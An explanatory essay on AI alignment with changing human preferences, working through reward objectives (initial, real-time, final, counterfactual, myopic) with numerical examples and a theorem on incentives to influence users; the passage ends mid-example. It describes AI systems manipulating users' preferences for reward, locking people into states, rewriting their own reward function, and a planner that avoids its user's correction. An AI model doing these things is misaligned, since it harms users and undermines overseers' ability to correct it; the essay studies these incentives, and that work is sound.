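# Does every choice of when to evaluate reward favour one temporal self?

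## The argument and the model behind it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want. Its standard methods represent those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and train the system to collect as much reward as it can. Developers usually treat this function as fixed, but people's preferences change, and a system that someone talks to every day can help to change them. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the system's work, a choice that a fixed reward function hides. It could be the person who first switched the system on, the person using it at a given moment, the person they have become by the end, or the person they would have been without it. A person as they are at one time, with the preferences they hold then, is usually called a temporal self. The term does not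 imply that several people share one body.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a woman named Alice. She tells her assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it overrules either the earlier Alice or the later one. The problem gets worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It may have learned during training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice then ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, which might have horrified the Alice who gave the first instruction.

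Recent experiments provide evidence that chatbots can change people's values, but their results differ on how long the change lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed how people judged violations of moral norms, and that the change persisted for at least two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a trial with 200 adults, some of whom talked through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini while the rest read a fixed AI-written reply to it. Conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Because both groups received AI advice, the trial measures the effect of conversation but not any effect the advice had on both groups.

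Cases closer to Alice's occur in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, they could not follow one person from approval to regret. Still, a developer who trains on the thumbs-up favours the user's judgment at the time of rating over any later judgment.

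### From one reward function to many

The textbook model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step t the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R then gives a number to what happened. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, and the number of steps over which the designer adds up reward is the horizon, H. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of this sum:

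$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Nothing in the sum carries a date at which somebody made the judgment. While the person's evaluations stay put, none is needed.

Carroll and colleagues extend the model to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts: a set of states S, a set Θ of cognitive states, a set of actions A, a transition function T, and a family of reward functions R<sub>θ</sub>, one for each θ in Θ. A cognitive state is whatever determines how the person evaluates the system's actions at a given time, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition function now gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. An action can therefore change the world, the person, or both. Since each cognitive state has its own reward function, the same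 event can receive different rewards depending on which cognitive state is used to evaluate it.

Carroll and colleagues define R<sub>θ</sub> as the output of the best available technique for learning what a person wants, applied while the person is in state θ. This output can reflect more than the person's values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, for example, but few people would call this a change in what they care about. They agree that such cases should generally not count, and they would also prefer to model changes in belief separately. But current techniques cannot cleanly separate these changes from changes in values, so the model uses the broader notion of cognitive states.

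A sceptic could still say that the conflict between Alice's earlier and later selves is partly measurement error, and that she has one true reward function. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a related distinction between legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system ought to follow, and illegitimate ones, which its developers might ignore. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists. Even if it did, they argue, finding it would require either a correct model of every human bias or a person in ideal conditions, fully informed and calm, and nobody can produce such a person. This argument is about what engineers can obtain, so it does not refute a philosopher who thinks one evaluation is right and the others mistaken. But that philosopher still has to tell the designer which evaluation is right.

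The model makes three simplifications that matter for what follows. It assumes that the designer knows all the reward functions and how actions change them. It includes only cognitive states that the person could reach under some policy. And its reward functions cannot directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, so a person in the model can object to an action but has no separate way to object to being changed. Full knowledge is far from realistic, but assuming it strengthens the argument. If a designer who knows every evaluation the person could come to have still cannot tell which policy is best, the difficulty does not come from ignorance.

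### Bob and the conspiracy feed

The smallest example in the paper concerns Bob, who uses a system that at each step either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The only thing that varies in Bob's world is his cognitive state, which is either natural or influenced. Showing him the content makes his state influenced, and doing nothing returns it to natural.

Natural Bob assigns +10 per step to inaction and −100 to conspiracy content, while Influenced Bob assigns −100 to inaction and +100 to conspiracy content. Each evaluates every step, including those the other lives through. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he lost interest.

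Natural Bob's best policy is permanent inaction and influenced Bob's is permanent influence, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity, meaning that no single policy in a DR-MDP is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of R<sub>θ</sub> over the horizon. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can never be ambiguous. If a DR-MDP does have a policy that is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, that policy is an obvious candidate for the designer, though it may not be optimal under real-time reward, defined below.

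### Choosing an objective is choosing a judge

To train a system, a designer needs a way to rank policies. Carroll and colleagues use a utility function U(ξ), where the trajectory ξ is the complete record of states, cognitive states and actions from the first step to the last. The best policy is the one with the highest expected U.

By definition, every policy in a normatively ambiguous case is less than optimal according to at least one self. So whichever policy U ranks highest, some self would have preferred another. Which self loses out depends on how U uses the reward functions. For each step of the trajectory, the designer can use the reward function of the self who lives through it, an earlier self who may strongly disapprove, a later self whom the system may have manipulated, or even a self who could have existed but never did.

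The table lists the five answers that recur throughout the debate, each as a quantity for the system to maximise in expectation. In the last row, π<sub>noop</sub> is the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing.

| Objective | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person as they were at the start judges every step. |
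| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are at each step judges that step. |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person who comes out at the end looks back and judges every step. |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are now judges the next step, and nothing later counts. |
| Counterfactual reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person they would have been at each step, had the system done nothing, judges that step. |

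The counterfactual formula includes the inner sum because people may change unpredictably even when left alone. The sum weights each possible self by the chance that the person would have become that self without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this objective natural shifts reward, and it is one of eight they compare. The remaining three are real-time reward with a ban on any policy that alters how the person would have developed, a reward function that the designer chooses as the correct one, and a rule that allows only policies that no self rates below inaction.

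Engineers seldom write a θ into their reward formulas. They write R, and the way they collect feedback determines the missing subscript. Suppose a company asks users of a chatbot to rate each reply as it arrives, trains a model to predict those ratings, and then trains the chatbot to maximise their total over a conversation. This is close to real-time reward. If the company instead asks for a single rating of the whole conversation at the end, the result is close to final reward. Both correspondences rest on idealised assumptions, as Carroll and colleagues stress about all such comparisons. One is that the system can tell from the conversation what state the user is in. Even so, the choice of when to ask for a rating can look like interface design and still determine which self's evaluation counts.

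### Ten steps with Bob

Bob's case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the horizon is ten steps and Bob starts out natural. We can then compare a system that never acts with one that shows him conspiracy content at every step.

| Objective | Always inaction | Always conspiracy content | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 100 | −1,000 | Inaction |
| Real-time reward | 100 | 800 | Conspiracy content |
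| Final reward | 100 | 1,000 | Conspiracy content |
| Counterfactual reward | 100 | −1,000 | Inaction |
| Myopic reward (each step, Bob natural) | 10 | −100 | Inaction |

If the system does nothing, Bob stays natural and gives each of the ten steps +10, for a total of 100 under every objective that adds up the steps. The differences are in the totals for showing him content. Under initial reward, natural Bob judges all ten items at −100 each, for a total of −1,000. Counterfactual reward gives the same total, since Bob would have stayed natural had the system done nothing. Under real-time reward, natural Bob gives the first item −100, but from the second step on he is influenced and gives the other nine +100 each, for a total of 800. Under final reward, influenced Bob gives all ten items +100, including the first, which he hated when he saw it. A myopic system compares 10 with −100 at the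 first step and does nothing. Bob is therefore still natural at the second step, and the system makes the same choice at every step to the end.

Under each objective, the winner in the table is the best of all 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions, so mixing the two actions does not help. Real-time and final reward therefore have what Carroll and colleagues call an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have under inaction. The definition does not require the system to intend anything.

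Initial, counterfactual and myopic reward agree largely because of the set-up. Bob starts out natural and stays natural if the system leaves him alone, so the initial Bob, the Bob without the system and the current Bob are all natural Bob. With a different starting point, or a person who would have changed anyway, the three objectives can differ.

Carroll and colleagues defend the numbers as answers people would plausibly give if asked to put a value on each outcome. A man with strong views about conspiracy theorists might well report a great dislike of becoming one. The ambiguity depends mostly on the signs of the scores, but their size can change which outcome an objective favours. If we divide influenced Bob's scores by 20, so that he gives content +5 and inaction −5, he still wants the content every time, natural Bob still never wants it, and the case is as ambiguous as before. But real-time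 reward for permanent influence drops from 800 to −55, final reward drops from 1,000 to 50, and both objectives now favour inaction, which still scores 100.

So those two verdicts depend on measuring different selves' satisfaction on the same scale. Real-time reward adds natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's. Final reward instead compares the total from natural Bob if the system leaves him alone with the total from influenced Bob if it influences him. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such intertemporal comparisons are meaningful. Initial reward does not need them, because the same Bob judges both policies.

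### Can the person's state go into the world's state?

Someone trained in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, may suspect that the problem arises only because the model's state leaves out Bob's cognitive state, θ. Since θ is a fact about the world like any other, it can be added to the state, so that the system observes the pair (s, θ) and a single reward function R depends on that pair. The model is then an ordinary MDP again, and the standard theory identifies the best policy. George Stigler and Gary Becker made a similar argument in economics in 1977, when they proposed explaining behaviour by stable tastes and changing circumstances rather than changes of taste.

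The single reward function needs one value for the step at which natural Bob sees his first item of content and becomes influenced Bob. Natural Bob would enter −100 and influenced Bob +100. A designer who always enters the judgment of the person before the action has chosen real-time reward, which gives permanent influence a score of 800. A designer who always enters the judgment of the person after the action gives it 1,000. A third designer could enter −100 for conspiracy content whichever Bob is watching, which produces initial reward. All three designers have written a valid reward function over the pair (s, θ), but they disagree about what the system should do.

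Carroll and colleagues reply with a dilemma. If the enlarged state comes with a convention for assigning rewards, most naturally the one that yields real-time reward, then that convention needs defending like any other choice of which self should judge. If it comes with no convention, the question is as open as it was in the DR-MDP. They add that the natural convention discards information. People have opinions about situations in which they would feel differently, and some of these opinions matter a great deal, such as a person's present horror at the thought of being happily manipulated later. Natural Bob's −100 for the content that influenced Bob enjoys is one such opinion, and real-time reward leaves it out.

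The objection is partly right. The paper proves that for any U, one can build an ordinary MDP in which the same policies are best. The state records the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(ξ). Every trajectory keeps its original score, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the construction starts from U, so it only puts a decision about whose evaluation counts into standard notation after someone has made it.

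### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

"Every choice of when to evaluate reward favours one temporal self" can mean three things, and writers slide between them.

On the weak reading, every objective includes some rule about whose evaluation counts. The argument from normative ambiguity supports this directly. The failure of the bookkeeping reply also supports it, because designers who leave θ out of the formula have still adopted a rule without noticing. The weak reading does not imply that the rule is unfair, since an average that gives every self equal weight is also such a rule.

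On the middle reading, which goes further, each of the five objectives gives authority to one standpoint. Kanwal and Tran (2026) read the 2024 paper roughly this way in *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal to govern how AI systems shape preferences over time. In their summary, each existing training method "implicitly privileges different moments along a preference trajectory". For example, methods that learn from demonstrations privilege early preferences, and recommender systems privilege immediate engagement. The description fits initial reward easily, since one self judges everything. It fits real-time reward less obviously, since natural Bob judges one step in ten and influenced Bob judges the other nine. One could call "the self of the moment" a single standpoint, or say that real-time reward divides authority among many selves and lets the system decide how many steps each gets. The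 middle reading therefore has to be checked separately for each objective, and for some of the five the answer depends on what counts as a standpoint.

On the strong reading, neutral aggregation is impossible, meaning that no rule can combine the evaluations of all the selves without favouring some of them because of when they exist. Examining five objectives, or eight, cannot establish this, because a rule not yet examined might succeed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that a straightforward solution "may not exist", but they do not claim to have shown that neutral aggregation is impossible. Kanwal and Tran write that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which preferences should count. This does not establish the strong reading either, since one of the available assumptions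 might be neutral.

Support for the strong reading has to come from elsewhere. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that nobody can in practice assess a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment. But a sum of such evaluations can still be fair to each of them. A second argument is that Bob's exact numbers also fit the story of Diana, a tired woman with an AI personal trainer whose influence many people would welcome, so a rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike. The most ambitious argument uses Arrow's theorem, the 1951 result about combining the rankings of several voters, and requires showing that the selves of one person meet the theorem's conditions.

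## Initial reward: the assistant that holds Derek to an old ambition

Of the five objectives, initial reward has the simplest argument for being safe. The person's first reward function scores every step, and no action can change what that person thought before the system began. Real-time reward gave the system a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the influenced Bob's scores counted towards the total. Initial reward ignores every later change of preference, so the system seems to have nothing to gain by causing one. The first self also has a moral advantage, since it is the only self the system cannot have manipulated.

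The objective resembles a common way of building AI systems, in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the system to score well on those predictions. Carroll and colleagues point out that, on one interpretation, this is initial reward, because the reward model reflects what people wanted when they gave their ratings, and developers don't ask them again during the later training. In their example, a therapy chatbot learned Charlie's preferences before his therapy began. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. This is an odd result for therapy, since patients often start it to change how they think.

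### Derek becomes a poet

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, recalls that from age 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. He wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. The wish then faded, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. Parfit asks whether his old wish gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it gives him a strong one.

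Carroll and colleagues adapt this into a case they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he finds he dislikes the life, and from then on he assigns a reward of −10 to every step at which the assistant keeps him at it.

Suppose that Derek, while he only dreams of poetry, assigns +10 to each step of encouragement. He assigns 0 to being left alone, both as a dreamer and as a poet. The horizon is again ten steps.

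| What the assistant does | Total by the first Derek's scores | Total by the scores of Derek at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him at every step | 100 | −80 |

The assistant encourages Derek at every step because that earns the most reward under his initial preferences. After one step, he no longer has those preferences and dislikes being a poet. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition and done nothing about it. So initial reward has an influence incentive here, and the influence moves him away from the preferences the assistant is trying to satisfy.

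The assistant cannot gain by changing the judge, since the judge is fixed, but the safety argument overlooked that Derek is also part of what the judge evaluates. His ambition concerns his own life, so the assistant can fulfil it only by changing how he lives, and living differently changes what he wants. Derek's dislike of poetry does not affect the assistant's reward.

The −80 in the table could be far worse. If the poet assigns −k to each step instead of −10, the total when each step is scored by Derek as he is at that step is 10 − 9k, which is −8,990 for k = 1,000. The first Derek's total doesn't depend on k, so it is still 100 and the assistant still encourages him at every step. This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. The result doesn't depend on comparing one Derek's points with the other's,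 because the poet's own scores for his nine steps total −9k, and they would have totalled 0 if the assistant had stopped.

A defender of initial reward can reply that the first Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues agree that real-time reward has its own faults as a standard, but they still think it undesirable for a system to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. The example shows that initial reward sets no limit to such unhappiness, but not how often real ambitions turn out this way.

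### Bob, recorded on the wrong day

Initial reward looked safe with Bob only because he started out natural. Suppose the developers record his preferences on a day when he is already influenced. Influenced Bob wants conspiracy content at every step, so showing it at all ten steps scores 1,000 and never showing it scores −1,000. If the system did nothing, Bob would be natural again after one step, but it shows him the content every time and so keeps him influenced. This is lock-in, which means keeping a person in a cognitive state they would otherwise have left.

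Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that Bob returns to his natural state on his own. On the day this happens, he no longer wants the content and would assign −100 to the next item. The system still assigns it +100 because it uses the preferences it recorded at the start. It therefore shows him the item and influences him again.

One remedy is to record Bob's preferences again every month. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a person who is locked in may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. A new recording would help if it fell on a day when Bob was in his natural state, but such days are rare because the system has been showing him content all month.

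### Planning again at every step

A more thorough remedy is to update the judge all the time, so that the system always plans with the reward function the person has now. Researchers worked out this design for a different problem. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to stop a capable system from rewriting its own reward function. A standard system may do this because some functions are easier to satisfy than others. One solution, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is called current-reward-function optimisation. At each step k, the system uses the reward function in force at that step, R<sub>θ<sub>k</sub></sub>, to score everything still to come:

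$$\sum_{t=k}^{H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Rewriting the function would then earn the system nothing by its present standard, because the rewritten function plays no part in the scoring.

At the first step, when k is 0, this sum equals initial reward, and Carroll and colleagues list Everitt's work among the precedents for that objective. At each later step the subscript changes, so the person as they are at that step judges the rest of the future. This differs from real-time reward because each plan leaves out how later selves will score their own time steps, and from myopic reward because each plan runs to the end of the horizon.

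A system built this way may undo its own work. Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid in which a system can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. If its function changes from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, the system may spend several steps bringing rocks in and then several more taking them out. Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent, and how the system plans for it turns out to matter a great deal. A TI-aware system, where TI stands for time inconsistency, plans in the knowledge that its later actions will serve a later function. A TI-unaware system plans as if it would serve its present function to the end. (A later version of the paper calls the two designs TI-considering and TI-ignoring.)

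In one version of the grid, the system starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks, and walking over the user's square corrects the function. The best TI-aware plan is to avoid the user and collect rocks, because a corrected system would stop collecting them. A TI-unaware system has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

The same two designs would treat Derek very differently. A TI-unaware assistant encourages him at the first step, finds at the second that he dislikes being a poet, and stops. If he then drifts back to his old ambition, it starts again at the third. If this cycle continues for ten steps, it encourages him five times, and never while he is a poet who would hate it. The scores Derek gives at each step add up to 50, far better than −80. But if each step lasts a year, Derek takes up poetry every odd year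 and gives it up every even one. Few people would choose such a life, even though each plan makes sense to Derek as he is at that step.

A TI-aware assistant would foresee at the first step that the poet will want to stop. Stopping is a loss by the first Derek's scores, so the assistant has a reason to prevent the change of heart, perhaps by keeping him away from anyone who might talk him out of poetry. Everitt and Hutter show that, under certain assumptions, the only aim such a system can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. This may be a useful protection against accidents when the function is stored in a computer. But when the function describes what a person wants, preserving it means keeping the person from changing their mind, so the assistant would be pursuing lock-in deliberately.

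TI-unaware planning therefore looks like the better design for an assistant. Everitt and Hutter prove that a TI-unaware system has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function, meaning that it never aims to change the function as a means to something else. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the current reward function, and that the function is private, which means it cannot directly affect the state of the world. A person's preferences are not private in this sense. Derek will write poems only if he is motivated to, so an assistant with the goal of getting poems written has to work on his motivation.

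The proof also leaves out side effects. Derek's dislike of the poet's life doesn't serve the assistant's purposes, so it is not an instrumental goal, but it still happens. Carroll and colleagues accept that initial reward removes "direct" incentives for influence, but their definition of an influence incentive is broader and includes side effects like this one.

Replanning at every step helps the Bob who happens to wake up natural, because the system would then stop showing him content, but not the Bob who stays influenced, because he asks for more at every step. It also lets later selves decide only what earlier plans have left open. Everitt and Hutter describe a TI-unaware system that starts a diamond-making process nobody can stop, even though its user will soon stop wanting diamonds. An assistant that persuaded Derek to sell his house for the sake of his poetry would leave the later Derek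 with the same problem.

### How quickly recorded preferences go out of date

These cases are invented, and their practical importance depends partly on how long a record of someone's preferences stays accurate. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this for moral judgments. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 pairs each over about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

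On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. The researchers then trained several AI models to predict people's choices and compared the 147 steadiest participants with the 153 least steady. A model fitted to each individual had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. When the researchers trained individual models on one session and tested them on later ones, the error rate for the least steady group rose clearly over time in three cases out of four.

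If steady carelessness were the only cause of a model's errors, they would be about as large on the last day as on the second. The errors grew, which suggests that some participants were changing how they decided, although growing fatigue could produce the same pattern. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Choices alone do not show whether such a change is legitimate, so the researchers conclude that they would need to ask people for their reasons.

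A defender of initial reward could also deny that these figures are errors. A model trained on the first session is wrong about the fourth only if it ought to serve the person as they are in the fourth. The experiment shows that a person's present judgments can differ from those recorded only days earlier, even when nobody has tried to influence them, but it doesn't show which should prevail. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices, and real doctors, or people deciding about their own lives, might choose more consistently.

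### The nobleman's promise

Sometimes it does seem right to follow the earlier judgment. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent.

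Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that her husband cannot release her from the promise, since she made it to the young man she married. An assistant that followed initial reward would do what she promised to do. If she is right to keep the promise, it is not always wrong to hold someone to what they used to want.

Parfit himself raises the objection that most people believe anyone of sound mind can release others from a promise made to them. There are exceptions, such as a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, but addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, whereas the nobleman has changed his views with a clear mind. Parfit says the wife can therefore think herself still bound only if she believes that the man asking is in some sense not the man she promised. This belief is sensible on Parfit's view of personal identity. He argues that what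 matters in a person's survival is the psychological connection between earlier and later times, through memory, character and intention, and that this connection comes in degrees. Someone who thinks the husband is still the same man will say that he is free to release her. The nobleman's case therefore depends on treating temporal selves as more than a convenient way of speaking.

Parfit's poet seems to support the opposite conclusion, since the old wish appeared to have little force in that case. But Parfit uses the poet to ask what he himself now has reason to do, and the nobleman to ask what someone else owes the person who made the request. An assistant is in the position of the nobleman's wife. Even if Derek has no reason to write poems today, someone who promised the young Derek to keep him at it might still have a reason to try. Philosophers also dispute the verdict on the poet. In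 *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper expresses doubts about Parfit's case for thinking that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

The wife's duty, if she has one, arises because her husband foresaw that he might change, named the one matter on which he wanted to be held to his word, and asked her for a promise, which she gave. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, although her case may be closer to the smoker's. Derek merely had an ambition, and the influenced Bob had only the preferences that the developers recorded on a particular day. Initial reward gives all these earlier selves the same authority over everything the system does, because they came first. The middle reading, on which each objective gives authority to one standpoint, therefore fits initial reward exactly. This authority made the first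 Derek's scores the ones that counted, but it did not keep him in existence or make his life pleasant.

The first self may not want so much authority. Parfit notes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. Initial reward doesn't naturally include that condition, because the first reward function scores states of the world and actions regardless of what the person later wants. A designer could include it by counting the person's later requests as part of the state of the world. A first self who wished to defer to later ones could then give high scores to granting those requests. But the system would then get more reward if the later requests were easy to grant, so it could try to make them easier.

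## Real-time reward: the feed that changes Bob

Initial reward lets the first self judge years it will never live through. Real-time reward instead follows the principle that the self who experiences a step should score it. Since no self scores another's experience, this looks like the most neutral of the five objectives.

Many companies already use something like real-time reward. A recommender system, the program that picks the next post or video in a feed, usually counts a click or a minute of viewing as its reward. The click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that developers who train a recommender to maximise total engagement over time are in effect maximising real-time reward. Such a system has to predict how users' tastes develop, along with everything else that affects clicks. If some tastes bring more clicks than others, training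 will favour the posts that produce those tastes.

### Why influence pays from the third step

In Bob's case, ten steps of conspiracy content earned 800 points of real-time reward and ten steps of inaction earned 100. The system would choose the content even if it looked far fewer than ten steps ahead.

| Horizon | Always inaction | Always conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
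| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Natural Bob's dislike of the first item lowers the system's reward only once, and each later item earns 90 points more than inaction would have. Over H steps, showing content at every step earns 100H − 200 points and doing nothing at every step earns 10H, so showing content earns more when H is at least 3. No mixture of the two earns more than the better of them.

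A stronger objection from natural Bob only delays this. If he scores the first item at −c instead of −100, content still wins whenever c is less than 90H − 100. Over ten steps he would have to score it below −800 to keep the content away, and over a hundred steps below −8,900.

A defender of real-time reward can answer that natural Bob should have scored the first item at −1,000, because he hates all ten items and knows that the first will turn him into someone who watches nine more. Content would then total −100 and lose to inaction. But this makes natural Bob the judge of the whole future, as he is under initial reward, with influenced Bob's scores for the last nine items added on top. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influenced Bob could do the same. If natural Bob may lower his score until the content loses, influenced Bob may raise his own scores until it wins, and each can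 keep adjusting in response to the other.

### The general result

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward leads to influence in a class of cases. Their Theorem 1 applies to a finite DR-MDP with only two cognitive states, an original state A, where the person starts, and an influenced state B. The model must be deterministic, so each action has only one possible outcome. The person moves from A to B only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which the system must be able to reach, and the change is irreversible.

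The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when the system follows policy π from state s and the person starts in cognitive state θ. Let s<sub>0</sub> be the starting state and s′ the state straight after the influence action. The condition is that, for some policy π and some ε greater than zero,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) - \max_{\pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) > \epsilon$$

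where the maximum runs over all policies π<sub>A</sub> that never take the influence action. If the condition holds, real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In plain terms, suppose the system can keep the influenced self even slightly better satisfied than it could ever keep the original self, each by its own scores. Then a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person.

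The proof starts from the fact that the model is finite and deterministic. A system that follows a fixed policy must eventually return to an earlier situation, and from then on it repeats the same loop. Its long-run average is the average over that loop, so whatever happened before the loop doesn't affect it.

Suppose a policy heads for the state where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and follows π from then on. The journey and the influence may reduce reward a great deal, but they happen only once. The policy's long-run average reward, measured from the start, is therefore as high as π's average after the influence, and it beats every policy without influence by more than ε per step. This lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps h, so it eventually exceeds any one-off loss. There are only finitely many fixed policies without influence, so at some horizon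 the influencing policy has overtaken them all. A policy without influence that changes course as the end approaches can gain only a limited amount over the best loop, so it eventually falls behind too.

The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. The same conclusion follows directly from the table, since the system can keep him influenced for as long as it keeps showing him content.

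A very small advantage is enough to meet the condition. Suppose Bob could never change back, and influenced Bob scored each item at only 10.1, barely more than the 10 that natural Bob gives to inaction. Compared with inaction, the system loses 110 points on the first item and gains 0.1 on each later one, so influencing Bob yields a higher total reward after about 1,100 steps. A feed that shows a hundred posts a day reaches that point in eleven days.

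Many developers discount future rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. This removes weak incentives to influence Bob. If influence gained only 0.1 per item, it would be worthwhile over an unlimited horizon only if γ were above 0.999. With Bob's original scores, though, influence is worthwhile at any γ above 0.55, and developers commonly choose 0.9 or more.

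The advantage also has to last. In another of the paper's examples, the system commits at the outset to either inaction or influence. Inaction yields a reward of 1 per step. Influence yields −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence gives the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. From 16 steps on, inaction does, because the influenced self's enjoyment has faded too far, so a system that planned that far ahead would leave the person alone.

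The theorem applies whether or not the change is for the better. A tutor that gives a bored pupil a lasting love of music meets the condition, and so would Bob's feed if its effect on him were permanent.

### The system decides who judges

Real-time reward gives every step equal weight, but it doesn't give every self equal weight. Suppose a person spends N<sub>θ</sub> of the H steps in cognitive state θ and gives those steps an average score of r<sub>θ</sub>. The total is then

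$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{\theta} N_{\theta}\, r_{\theta}$$

The policy determines the numbers N<sub>θ</sub>, whereas the voters in an ordinary election exist before anyone counts the votes. When the system shows Bob content for ten steps, natural Bob would score the last nine items at −100 each, but he is no longer there to score them, so the sum excludes his −900.

The self that gains from this need not be a late one. Suppose natural Bob scored inaction at 200 instead of 10, and the system began interacting with Bob when he was already influenced. Over four steps or more, real-time reward would then favour turning him back, even though influenced Bob would score the first step at −100. The system gives more time to whichever self scores the things it can offer most highly.

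On the middle reading of the original claim, each objective gives authority to one standpoint. For real-time reward, this is therefore wrong if a standpoint means a date, but closer to the truth if it means a kind of person, in this case someone who is easy to please.

### Overruling both selves

Influenced Bob at least wanted the content. Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which real-time reward favours an action that neither self wants. If the system does nothing, the person ends up in state A. If it takes an influence action, they end up in state B.

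| | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Self A's score | 5 | 0 |
| Self B's score | 25 | 20 |

Each self prefers inaction by 5 points at every step, including the steps the other lives through. Permanent inaction is therefore the best policy for both, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. Suppose the person starts as A, with a horizon of three steps.

| Plan | Self A's total | Self B's total | Real-time reward |
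|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction throughout | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Influence, influence, inaction | 5 | 65 | 45 |

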